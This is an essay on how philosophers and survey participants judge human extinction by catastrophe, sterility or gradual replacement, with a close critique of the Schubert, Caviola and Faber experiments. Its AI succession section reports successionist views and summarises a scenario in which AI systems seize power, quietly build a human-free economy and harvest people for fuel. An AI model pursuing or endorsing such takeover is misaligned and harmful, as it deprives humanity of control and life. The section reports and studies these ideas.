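# How Ordinary People Judge Human Extinction by Infertility, by Catastrophe and by Gradual Replacement

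## Ways humanity could end, and what there is to judge

Human extinction is the permanent end of the human species. Philosophers have long argued about whether it would be bad and why, and in recent years psychologists have asked the public as well. The answers are hard to interpret because "extinction" covers events that have little in common except that no humans remain.

In *catastrophic extinction*, humanity ends because an event kills everyone alive. For example, a war or an engineered pandemic might kill all eight billion people within a few weeks.

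Suppose instead that a virus leaves everybody healthy but permanently sterile. Nobody dies any sooner, but no more babies are born, and a little over a century later the last person dies of old age. This is *extinction by infertility*, in which humanity ends because nobody has any more children, while those alive live out their lives.

Or suppose that people have fewer children in each generation, for ordinary reasons, while AI systems take over running companies, doing science, making art and governing. Some centuries later the last humans die, and a civilization continues without them. This is one form of *gradual replacement*, a slow change in which other beings take humanity's place without mass killing.

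| | Catastrophic extinction | Extinction by infertility | Gradual replacement by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early deaths | Everyone alive | None from the virus itself | None |
| Frustrated wishes for children | Cut short along with the lives | Nearly everyone who wanted a child | Few, if people freely choose small families |
| Unborn human generations | All later ones | All later ones | All later ones, after a slow decline |
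| Human culture | Stops at once | Fades over a century, with time to record it | May continue without humans |
| Successor | None | None | AI systems |

No two columns differ in only one row, so it is hard to tell from people's answers which difference they are responding to. People who find the virus much less bad than the war may be counting deaths, while those who find them about equally bad may be thinking of the generations who will never live, of music that nobody will play again, or of the misery of couples who wanted a child. People also add details of their own. A reader who wonders who will nurse the last generation once everyone is over seventy may imagine early deaths in a scenario that was meant to have none.

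### Dying out and being gone

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of "Going Extinct" from the state of "Being Extinct", based on the distinction between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or can mind both. Similarly, someone can object to how humanity ends, to there being no humans afterwards, or to both.

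The war and the sterilizing virus lead to the same state through different processes, so if a person judges one worse than the other, the reason must lie in the process. But the badness they share may not lie in the state, because both processes involve a lot of misery. Isolating the state would require an ending with nothing wrong in the process. The closest case philosophers have found is a world in which everyone freely decides not to have children.

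Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives a simple reason to think that deaths can't be all there is to judge about extinction. Billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, even if humanity survives. The difference if humanity goes extinct is that nobody outlives them.

Mogensen also points out that how bad extinction would be depends on what we compare it with. He borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young person steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. If the alternative is that the bus only maims her and she dies a few weeks later, she lost very little by dying, which is absurd. McMahan's remedy is to imagine that the cause of her death was completely absent, while keeping as much as possible of her life up to then. For the virus, this means comparing the childless world with one in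 which the virus never appeared, rather than one in which it narrowly failed to reach everybody. If a survey doesn't state the comparison, participants can each pick their own.

### Three families of view

Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe is worse the more people it kills. People disagree about how much worse it becomes when the last person dies and humanity goes extinct.

What Torres calls *equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. The absence of humans afterwards adds nothing, because nobody is there to suffer from it. On such a view, if people everywhere freely stopped having children and nobody suffered for it, there would be nothing to regret. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, still thinks that a catastrophe killing everyone would be horrific beyond anyone's power to imagine. Torres also argues that the last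 people might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, since nobody could console them with the thought that life goes on. Samuel Scheffler's scenario of worldwide infertility relies on a similar thought. So even an equivalence theorist can think a sterilizing virus very bad.

On *further-loss views*, the badness jumps when the last people die. Derek Parfit, for example, claimed that the step from 99% of humanity dying to 100% matters more than the step from nobody dying to 99%. These views differ on what the further loss is. For a total utilitarian, who wants the sum of wellbeing to be as large as possible, it is all the happy lives that nobody will live. Carl Sagan put the number at 500 trillion, assuming ten million more years, a steady population and lifetimes of a hundred years (which implies five billion people alive at a time). Others point to science and art that nobody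 will carry further, to the loss of the only beings known to act for moral reasons, or to the dead, whom nobody will remember. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be that no generations follow, which they considered far worse than the painful deaths of billions. Anyone who agrees with them should find the virus almost as bad as the war.

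*Pro-extinctionist views* hold that a world without humans would be better than one with them, however terrible the process of dying out. David Benatar, their best-known defender, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. He concludes that every birth is a net harm. Other pro-extinctionists point to the damage people do to animals and ecosystems. Almost none of them want anyone killed. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter, in which people stop having children. Antinatalism is the wider position that assigns a negative value to reproduction. Häyry and Sukenick (2024) defend it and acknowledge that the species would cease to exist if people stopped having children.

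The dispute between equivalence and further-loss theorists rests on whether something can be bad if it is bad *for* nobody. If humans were gradually replaced through a gentle, freely chosen handover, an equivalence theorist would see nothing to lament. A further-loss theorist would have to ask whether the successors could provide what humans no longer did. Machines might well finish physics, and they might remember the dead, but it is less clear whether they could be happy. Even happy machines would hardly reassure Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life of any kind.

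### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

Calling an outcome bad is different from saying that somebody did wrong. An asteroid could end humanity without anyone having done wrong. Mogensen uses the philosophers' term *axiology* for a theory of which outcomes are better than others. He assumes that such a theory has some bearing on what people ought to do, but not that it settles the matter.

The two questions are easiest to tell apart when people end humanity by choice. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and after they die there are no more humans. Parfit asks whether this would be bad and whether they would have acted wrongly. No one in the case dies early, and no one is forced to give up having children. Some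 pessimists answer no to both questions, because they think life involves too much suffering to inflict on anybody. Some optimists also answer no. Parfit thought them deeply mistaken, given what later generations could achieve over the next million or billion years. *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, an article on Parfit's ethics, casts some doubt on whether his own ideas support him, and places him just two premises short of antinatalism.

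In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers only whether human extinction would be wrong. She lists four possible reasons: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would mean the loss of rational life and civilization, it would bring suffering or death to existing people, and it would traumatize them psychologically. She then applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Only people with something at stake can reject a principle, and people who never exist have nothing at stake, so only the last two reasons remain. On this view, a terrorist who sterilized the world would wrong billions of people, but a generation that freely stopped having children would wrong nobody, provided no living person was harmed against their will.

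Her argument concerns only what people owe one another, so one can accept all of it and still consider the empty planet a great loss. The step most open to attack is the exclusion of possible people. If they could have a claim to be brought into existence, the first reason on her list would count.

Palazzi (2014), in *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?*, deals specifically with extinction through an interruption in human reproduction, and finds that moral philosophers have not given a promising explanation of why it would be wrong. Total utilitarianism would explain it, but Palazzi objects that the theory also permits people to break promises and betray friends for a slight gain in total happiness, and he thinks it is unlikely to become a common view of morality for that reason. This is partly a prediction about ordinary people, and he offers no survey to support it. He then constructs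 a moral view on which some kinds of extinction are permissible, but tentatively defends reasons for thinking a premature end would be wrong. One of these reasons concerns the gratitude and fairness people owe their ancestors. A person can be ungrateful to someone without harming them, so he doesn't need the puzzling idea that the living can harm the dead.

Palazzi answers the objection that people would never all give up having children by saying that the desire for children depends heavily on social conditions. He also describes a less fanciful route to extinction. If governments keep putting off action on climate change, people may in a few centuries have to choose between making large sacrifices themselves and leaving their descendants lives not worth living. Some might then decide not to have children.

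Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, yet called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Benatar, by contrast, holds that an empty world would be better but that killing people to bring it about would be wrong. The same person may therefore give different answers about the same story when asked how bad it is and how wrong it is, so researchers can't use one answer as a substitute for the other.

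### AI succession

*AI succession* means AI systems replacing humanity as the beings who carry on civilization, whether peacefully or by force. The definition leaves open whether humans agree to it, whether anyone dies early, whether the AI systems are conscious and whether the result is good.

The replacement of humanity by AI is distinct from enthusiasm for it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", and calls people who favour this replacement "AI successionists". Their views differ, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans while remaining open to digital species replacing them. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, a critic of such views, applies "successionist" to ideologies that present the replacement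 of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

Peaceful and forcible succession can be hard to tell apart halfway through. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI systems take power, and a world war follows between the humans who accept them and those who don't. The survivors then live pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI companions, while the systems build an economy that no longer needs people without the people noticing. This part of the story could be mistaken for gradual replacement, but the systems finally harvest the humans for materials and fuel.

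Philosophers disagree about whether AI succession would count as human extinction. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, so on their definitions humanity could outlast the last human body. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defines it as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything people can. She appeals to a kind of kinship, arguing that it may make no difference from a cosmic point of view who writes the symphonies, but it matters to us that humans do. Derek Shiller takes the most extreme position, arguing that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, people should bring about human extinction to free resources for them. Finneron-Burns suspects that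 many people would resist this, and she presents her definition as one that captures what many of them value. She supports this claim about the public with philosophical argument rather than survey data.

### How a vignette experiment works

Researchers usually test such claims with vignettes, short written scenarios that participants read and judge. They write two or more versions that differ in one respect, such as whether the catastrophe kills people or makes them sterile, and a computer randomly assigns each participant to one version. With enough participants, each group has about the same share of parents, churchgoers and pessimists, so a difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording or from chance. Researchers can estimate how much chance might contribute. Suppose 60% of 200 people call one ending terrible and 45% of another 200 call the other terrible. The gap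 is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is probably real but might be small. Some researchers instead show every version to every participant. This reveals how each person ranks the endings, but participants may guess what the study is about and try to be consistent.

Randomly assigning participants to groups does not make them representative of the public. Participants in these studies are often volunteers who answer online surveys for small payments, and they tend to be younger and better educated than the population around them. Researchers can use quotas to match a country's mix of age, sex and ethnicity, but the sample still includes only people who sign up for surveys. A single figure, such as the share of people who think extinction the worst possible outcome, can therefore be generalised to the public only with caution. A difference between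 randomly assigned groups can usually be generalised more safely, unless the people missing from the sample would have reacted differently to the change in wording. This is a real concern when the story involves AI, because people who earn money on survey websites may well know more about AI than their neighbours do, and may have their own reasons to fear or welcome it.

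## Whether people find extinction much worse than near-extinction

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) based his claim about the last 1% of deaths on a comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

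Parfit's reason was the amount of time at stake. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, civilization so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him. He also expected agreement from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, because the highest achievements in science, art and the struggle for a just world probably lie ahead. He thought that progress could be greatest in non-religious ethics, because so few people had worked on it.

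Parfit offered no data on what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction 35 years later in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations that could influence the answers, and his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, so that participants would find it plausible that humanity could recover.

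Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. In the *expected ranking*, no catastrophe comes first, the 80% catastrophe (*near-extinction*) second and extinction last. Only people who gave this ranking were then asked which of two differences in badness was greater. The *first difference* is between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and the *second difference* is between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert and colleagues describe anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

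### What makes the second difference greater

Suppose that N people are alive, that F more would live later if humanity survived, and that a life never lived counts as much as a life cut short. Near-extinction costs 0.8N lives, which is the first difference. Extinction costs the remaining 0.2N and all the future lives as well, so the second difference is 0.2N + F. The second is greater when

0.2N + F > 0.8N, that is, when F > 0.6N.

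With eight billion people alive, the second difference is greater only if the future would hold more than 4.8 billion lives. In Parfit's version, where 99% die, the first difference is 0.99N and the second is 0.01N + F, so F must exceed 0.98N, or about 7.8 billion. Lowering the toll to 80% therefore made it easier to agree with Parfit that the second difference is greater. He predicted that most people would choose the first, so if they still do at 80%, the result supports his prediction somewhat more strongly than the same result at 99% would.

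Both thresholds are far below the 500 trillion future lives that Carl Sagan estimated. Someone who valued a future life at only a ten-thousandth of a present one would still count Sagan's figure as equivalent to 50 billion present lives, about ten times what the 80% version requires. So anyone who takes a long future seriously and gives future lives even a little weight ought to choose the second difference.

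There is an important exception. The formula assumes that humanity recovers from near-extinction, and participants may doubt it. If they put the chance of recovery at q, near-extinction also carries an expected loss of (1 − q)F future lives. The first difference grows to 0.8N + (1 − q)F, the second shrinks to 0.2N + qF, and the second is greater only when

(2q − 1)F > 0.6N.

When q is one half or less, the left side is zero or negative, so no number of future lives can make extinction uniquely bad. To someone who expects the survivors to starve or give up, the 80% catastrophe already eliminates most of the future.

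The loss doesn't have to consist of lives, either. Let D be the badness of everyone alive being killed, and X the badness of anything else that goes with the end of humanity, such as Parfit's unfinished science. Then the second difference is greater when X > 0.6D. Someone could think the end of humanity is in itself half as bad as the killing of eight billion people, which would make it one of the worst things imaginable, and still choose the first difference. An equivalence theorist, for whom X is zero, would choose it too. Because both give the same answer, "not uniquely bad" is a much weaker description than it sounds.

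### What participants answered

Schubert and colleagues began with a simpler survey of 183 Americans, of whom 143 (78%) called human extinction "bad" rather than "not bad". On seven-point scales, participants averaged 6.0 for how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented and 5.7 for whether they have a moral obligation to prevent it. They also tended to think that funding the prevention of extinction was more important than funding areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.4 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint.

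Later results suggest treating that last figure with care. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Their figures for badness are closer to the earlier ones. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of people said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The rest chose "neither good nor bad". The earlier yes-or-no question did not allow that answer, which may explain why the earlier figure was higher.

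For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues recruited 1,251 British people through the survey website Prolific and randomly assigned them to different versions of the question. They then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The control version presented the three outcomes without further comment.

In the *animals* version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, while still caring about the species. They chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect people, unlike losing dogs or pigs.

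The *salience* version kept the human catastrophe but added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct. They also read that it could still recover and have this future after many deaths, but that extinction would leave no future.

In the *utopia* version, the outcomes themselves were different. Without a catastrophe, humanity lives on for a very long time in a world with no wars, no crime and no depression. After near-extinction it recovers to its original size and then reaches the same utopia. After extinction no humans ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture is lost. (In a fifth version the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them.)

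The table gives the number of people who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) | 24 of 65 (37%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Animals | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) | not asked | not asked |
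| Salience | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) | 63 of 82 (77%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction, at least when the question doesn't draw their attention to what comes afterwards. About four in five people in the British and American control groups gave this answer, as did a smaller majority of the students.

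Schubert and colleagues recruited the 71 people in the last column through the effective altruism movement's newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. All of them had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They were included to check that answers to this rather odd question are related to what people do in real life, and evidently they are. But many of these people had probably already come across Parfit's argument, which is well known in those circles, so we can learn little from their answers about what an ordinary person would conclude after thinking it over.

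### Misprinted statistics

Several of the published test statistics for the British sample don't match the published counts. A chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the version made no difference. Across the control and animals versions, 148 of 434 British participants chose the second difference. If asking about zebras rather than humans made no difference, we would expect about 73 of the 213 people in the control group to have chosen it, but 50 did. To calculate the statistic, we reduce each gap between the actual and expected counts by half a person, which is a standard correction, then square it and divide by the expected count. Adding up the results for all four groups (control or animals, first or second difference) gives 20.1. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

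The paper prints 8.82 for this comparison, which is the correct value for the American sample. For the utopia version it prints 30.30, but the correct value from the counts is 119.3. The value 30.30 belongs to the comparison of salience with control, where the paper prints 29.90. That number belongs to the comparison of utopia with salience. It looks as though somebody pasted correct numbers into the wrong places. The other chi-squares agree with the counts, and the errors don't change any of the conclusions. The evidence that the animals and utopia versions made a difference in Britain is stronger than it appears from the printed figures.

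### Do people overlook the future?

Schubert and colleagues attribute the control result to people's strong feelings for the victims, which make them focus on the deaths, and to their neglect of the long-term consequences. The main evidence for neglect is the salience version. It told participants nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves, yet in both countries it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

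That jump has other possible explanations. Someone who reads "please remember to consider the long-term consequences" can guess which answer the researchers have in mind, and paid survey-takers often try to be helpful. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, raised this worry in a comment on the paper after what it called a quick skim. It compared the utopia version to "leading the witness" and doubted that participants had been given other reasonable perspectives. Its staff later decided not to commission a full evaluation.

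To help settle this, a study could have some participants read a few sentences about the suffering of the billions who die in an 80% catastrophe. If this reminder lowered the share as much as the other reminder raised it, the results would show mainly that people weigh whatever they have just read about. When Schubert presented the results at a conference (*Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, 2018), an audience member proposed a similar test, and he said that the team had not considered it.

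The animals version is less open to the charge of hinting, because it contains no reminder of any kind, and the share still rose from 23% to 44% in Britain. In the formula, D is smaller when the victims are zebras, so a smaller X is enough. That supports the first half of the researchers' explanation, about feeling for the victims. It fits the second half less well, because it seems unlikely that many participants, without a reminder, were adding up the happy lives of zebras in the distant future. Perhaps they just think that a species is worth keeping. We are also used to hearing about extinction from conservationists, who talk about species and rarely about individual animals. If people can care about the survival of zebras without thinking far ahead, they may care about the survival of humanity in the same way. Their answer to the control question may then have less to do with forgetting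 the future than with how heavily they weigh human deaths.

Doubts about recovery could also explain part of the salience effect. The control version doesn't mention what happens after 80% of people die. A participant could reasonably imagine that hospitals, farms and power stations stop working and that most of the survivors die too. The reminder told people that humanity could recover, so it may have raised their estimate of q as well as drawing their attention to F. Schubert acknowledged in his talk that some people may not expect humanity to recover. One more question, asking the control group how likely they thought recovery was, would have shown how much this mattered.

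### How much the quality of the future matters

The utopia version had the largest effect. The share rose from 50% to 77% in Britain and from 39% to 67% in the United States, and Schubert and colleagues infer that the quality of the future matters to people over and above the reminder. This seems likely, but the utopia version also makes recovery certain instead of possible, and its extinction explicitly involves a loss of knowledge and culture, which people might mind even if they care little about future happiness. Schubert called the utopia version "a very strong manipulation" and said it wasn't obvious that as many people would respond to a weaker one. It would have been informative to test a long future no better than the present, since that is roughly what people expect.

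The Americans in the first survey did expect this. Their average answer was 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant that the future would be about as good as the present. In a talk the year before, Schubert had mentioned a preliminary study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. He suggested that this pessimism might be a key reason why people don't consider extinction so important. He regarded this as good news, since it is easier to inform people than to change a deeply held moral conviction.

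Some evidence supports his view. The better people thought the future would be, the worse they considered extinction, with a correlation of 0.51, which is large for a survey of this kind. But the mild pessimism these surveys found can't explain the control result by itself. If the future is about as good as today and lasts for thousands of years, it still contains far more than 4.8 billion lives, most of them presumably about as good as ours. To still choose the first difference, people must also think that the future will be short, that near-extinction would probably destroy it anyway, that life today is barely worth living, or that lives which never begin don't count for much.

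That last possibility can't be dismissed as a failure to think ahead, because 50 of 215 British participants and 52 of 157 Americans chose the first difference in the utopia version, after reading that humanity would recover and then flourish for a very long time. Some of them may have skimmed the text or refused to believe in a world without crime, but others probably understood it and didn't think that missing out on such a future was worse than billions of deaths. Many people are lukewarm about the idea that an extra happy person makes the world better. The Unjournal read the control result as evidence that lay people's gut attitudes are neither total utilitarian nor particularly averse to extinction. The result is good evidence that they aren't total utilitarian, but it doesn't show a lack of aversion to extinction, because a person can be very averse to extinction and still have an X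 below 0.6D.

### Gut feeling and reflection

Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. A well-known example asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In both countries, people who scored higher on the test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

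The relationship is weak. For the British sample, the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.6, but its regression coefficient of 0.15 corresponds to 1.16, so 1.6 is probably a typo for 1.16. The American coefficient of 0.21 and odds ratio of 1.2 are consistent. An odds ratio of 1.16 means that one more point on the test would raise the figure for a group like the British control group from 23% to about 26%.

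The paper says only that this "could mean" that deliberation leads people to find extinction uniquely bad while intuition leads them to the opposite view. Warren's (2019) summary for the British Psychological Society, *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, made the firmer claim that relying on gut feelings prevents us from reflecting on the long term. But the experiment did not require some participants to think harder or longer than others. People who do well on the test also tend to be better with numbers and may have read more about the subject, and either could explain the link. To find out what deliberation does, researchers would have to make some randomly chosen participants deliberate, for instance by having them write down the best case for each answer before choosing.

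Schubert (2019) was more cautious in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. He wrote that the judgment "wasn't particularly stable", partly because the questions are hard and partly because most people haven't thought about them much. This seems the better description. If a few sentences can move a quarter of the British participants from one answer to the other, it is risky to treat either the original answer or the one given after the reminder as what people really think.

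### The people who ranked the outcomes differently

Everyone who did not give the expected ranking dropped out before the main question. Asked about them after his talk, Schubert put them at about 10% and said he wouldn't read too much into them, because online surveys always produce some answers that are difficult to understand. But in the published data they make up 17% of the British control group, 22% of the British salience group and 34% of the Oxford students in the control condition.

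It is unlikely that a third of a group of Oxford students misread the question. Some of them may have thought that surviving among billions of corpses would be worse than everyone dying at once, or that the planet would be better off without us. In the first survey, 40 of the 183 Americans said that extinction would not be bad. For anyone who ranks extinction as better than near-extinction, the second difference is negative, so they don't find extinction uniquely bad. Leaving them out makes the public look more worried about extinction than it is. Counting all the excluded people in the British control group this way lowers the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 19%.

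The exclusions also weaken the comparison between versions, because the randomly assigned groups may no longer be alike if one version led to more exclusions, or to the exclusion of different kinds of people. We can check how much this could affect the results by assuming the worst case, in which every excluded person in the control group would have chosen the second difference and no excluded person in the other groups would have.

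| Version | UK, all participants | US, all participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control (highest possible) | 94 of 257 (37%) | 47 of 164 (29%) |
| Animals (lowest possible) | 98 of 246 (40%) | 55 of 172 (32%) |
| Salience (lowest possible) | 97 of 248 (39%) | 58 of 177 (33%) |
| Utopia (lowest possible) | 165 of 248 (67%) | 105 of 175 (60%) |

The share favouring the second difference is still higher in every version than in the control. For the animals and salience versions, the gap shrinks to about four points or less, which could easily be chance, but the assumption behind these figures is implausibly unfavourable and the true gaps are probably much closer to the published ones. The utopia effect holds on any assumption. Parfit's prediction also holds for the British and American samples, because the highest possible share favouring the second difference in the control group is well below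 half. It might not hold for the students, because if all 34 of those excluded had favoured the second difference, the group's share would have risen to 59%.

### Replications and later evidence

The American sample was a replication and showed the same overall pattern, though in every version Americans were less likely than the British to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues also mention five supplementary studies with supporting results. A replication by an independent team is hard to find, though the experiment is short and inexpensive and its materials are public. Only 35% of the British participants were women, so the exact British percentages may not hold for the country as a whole.

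The closest later work is by Coleman and colleagues, one of whom was also on the original team. They asked 185 Americans to rate a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad, but didn't ask about the two differences. The most strongly supported reasons for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die in the event. The first two concern more than the victims, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people don't care what happens after the catastrophe.

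This finding is easier to reconcile with the idea that people don't think of the future unless somebody mentions it, because the researchers supplied the list of reasons. Participants who saw "future generations" on that list had received much the same prompt as those in the salience version. Asking people to say in their own words why extinction would be bad, before showing them any reasons, would reveal how many think of the future unprompted.

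## What changes when people become sterile instead of dying

If people find the first difference greater because they are thinking of the dead, fewer should find it greater when nobody dies. Schubert and colleagues tested this in the fifth version of their experiment. In the *sterilization condition*, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately makes 80% of the world's population sterile, and one that immediately makes everyone sterile. The text explained only that sterile people can't have children. The questions were the same as in the control version.

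The researchers expected sterility to draw less attention to immediate harm than death does. In his 2018 talk, Schubert said the lost future should be as bad as before, because humanity still ends if nobody can have children. More people should therefore find extinction uniquely bad when it happens through sterility.

| Sample | Control: people die | People become sterile | Rise, with margin of error |
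| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK public | 50 of 213 (23%) | 97 of 208 (47%) | 23 points, ± 9 |
| US public | 27 of 144 (19%) | 44 of 153 (29%) | 10 points, ± 10 |
| Both together | 77 of 357 (22%) | 141 of 361 (39%) | 17 points, ± 7 |

The share doubled in Britain, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The American result is much less clear. Its chi-square statistic is 3.55, just below the usual threshold of 3.84, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about six times in a hundred (p = 0.059). Without the half-person correction, which makes the test more cautious, the statistic is 4.08 and p is 0.043. The conclusion should not depend on this choice. The American data point to a rise, but its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

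Americans responded somewhat less than the British to every version of the experiment. The rise above the control was five or six points smaller in the United States for the animals, salience and utopia versions, and 13 points smaller for sterility. If the true gap for sterility were also about six points, we would expect an American rise of 17 points. The observed rise was ten, and a difference of seven points is well within the margin of error. The samples are therefore compatible with a similar effect in both countries, but also with a strong effect in Britain and a weak one in America. The pooled figure of 17 points is a reasonable best guess for both countries if the effect is similar, but doesn't describe either one if it isn't.

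Summaries make the finding look firmer than it is. The paper's abstract lists the effect of "less direct harm" without mentioning the borderline American result, though the main text reports it. Warren's summary gives only the British figure, and Schubert's blog post omits the sterilization condition.

In the ranking question, which came first, 361 of 419 people (86%) across both countries who read the sterilization version ranked no catastrophe best and universal sterility worst. In the control version, 357 of 421 (85%) gave the corresponding ranking. Removing the deaths therefore didn't make noticeably more people welcome the end of humanity, or even rank it above partial sterility. The similar numbers also make it less likely that exclusions caused the rise, although they can't rule this out. Under the worst-case assumption about the excluded people, the British gap shrinks to two points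 and the American gap reverses, with 26% in the sterilization condition against 29% in the control.

### Weighing sterility against death

The formula for the two differences needs only a small change. Let h be how bad it is to make a person sterile, as a fraction of how bad it is to kill them. Near-extinction now costs as much as 0.8hN deaths. Going from there to extinction costs a further 0.2hN, plus the F future lives. The second difference is greater when

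0.2hN + F > 0.8hN, that is, when F > 0.6hN.

For eight billion people, h = 1 gives the old threshold of 4.8 billion future lives. If sterility is a tenth as bad as death (h = 0.1), the threshold falls to 480 million. The value 0.1 is only an illustration. Someone who sees raising a family as the point of life might put h much higher, while someone who never wanted children might put it near zero. The value used must also be an average over everyone affected, including old people, who lose little by becoming sterile.

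The same change applies if we measure the loss in something other than lives. If D is the badness of killing everyone and X is the badness of losing whatever else ends with humanity, extinction is uniquely bad when X > 0.6hD. At h = 0.1, X only has to exceed 6% of the badness of killing eight billion people, instead of 60% at h = 1.

If only h changed between the versions, people in the pooled results fall into three groups. About 22% think X is large enough to outweigh the extra deaths in near-extinction. Another 17% think X outweighs the extra sterility but not the extra deaths. The remaining 61% either think X is too small to outweigh even the extra sterility, or something else keeps them from choosing the second difference.

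### Why most people still chose the first difference

That 61% is the more surprising part of the result, because without billions of deaths, the main reason for choosing the first difference should have been gone. Still, 111 of 208 British participants and 109 of 153 Americans chose it.

One explanation is that they cared about future people but didn't look very far ahead. When 80% of people become sterile, most of the next generation is never born. This loss belongs to the first difference, but the formula leaves it out. Suppose, for simplicity, that each generation would normally have eight billion people, and that after near-extinction each generation is twice as large as the last until the population recovers.

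| Generation after the catastrophe | People in it after near-extinction | Total missing so far: first difference | Total missing so far: second difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 billion | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 2 | 3.2 billion | 11.2 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 3 | 6.4 billion | 12.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| 4 | 8 billion | 12.8 billion | 19.2 billion |

Someone who thinks only of children and grandchildren will find the first difference greater, even if they consider sterility itself harmless. The second difference overtakes it only in the fourth generation, around a century later. Adding the harm to the living leaves the crossover in the fourth generation, whether h is 0.1 or 1. So for someone who gives an unborn life the same weight as an existing one, replacing death with sterility makes little difference, and the judgment depends on how far ahead they look. The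 change in wording should matter more to people who give unborn lives less weight, because the deaths make up more of their total.

Doubts about recovery are another possible reason. If q is the chance that humanity recovers, and we again ignore the missing generations, the second difference is greater when (2q − 1)F > 0.6hN. A smaller h can't change that ranking for anyone who puts q at one half or less. A participant might well be that doubtful, because if sterility strikes at random, both partners remain fertile in only 4% of couples (0.2 × 0.2). The other fertile people would have to find new partners or use donors, and governments might pressure them to have large families, or do worse.

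Participants may also have simply compared the numbers in the question, 80 and 100. Going from 0 to 80 is a bigger step than going from 80 to 100, so anyone who did this would choose the first difference whether the catastrophe killed people, sterilized them or affected zebras. Most people chose the second difference in the utopia version, which contained the same numbers, so a strong enough reason can override this habit. The sterilization version didn't supply such a reason and never mentioned extinction.

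This last omission matters more for sterility than for death. A catastrophe that kills 100% of people obviously ends humanity, but a reader told that everyone becomes sterile has to infer that humanity will end, and may wonder about frozen embryos or a cure. Doctors and scientists would still be alive, with decades to work on the problem, and a reader who expects them to succeed is judging a scenario in which humanity survives.

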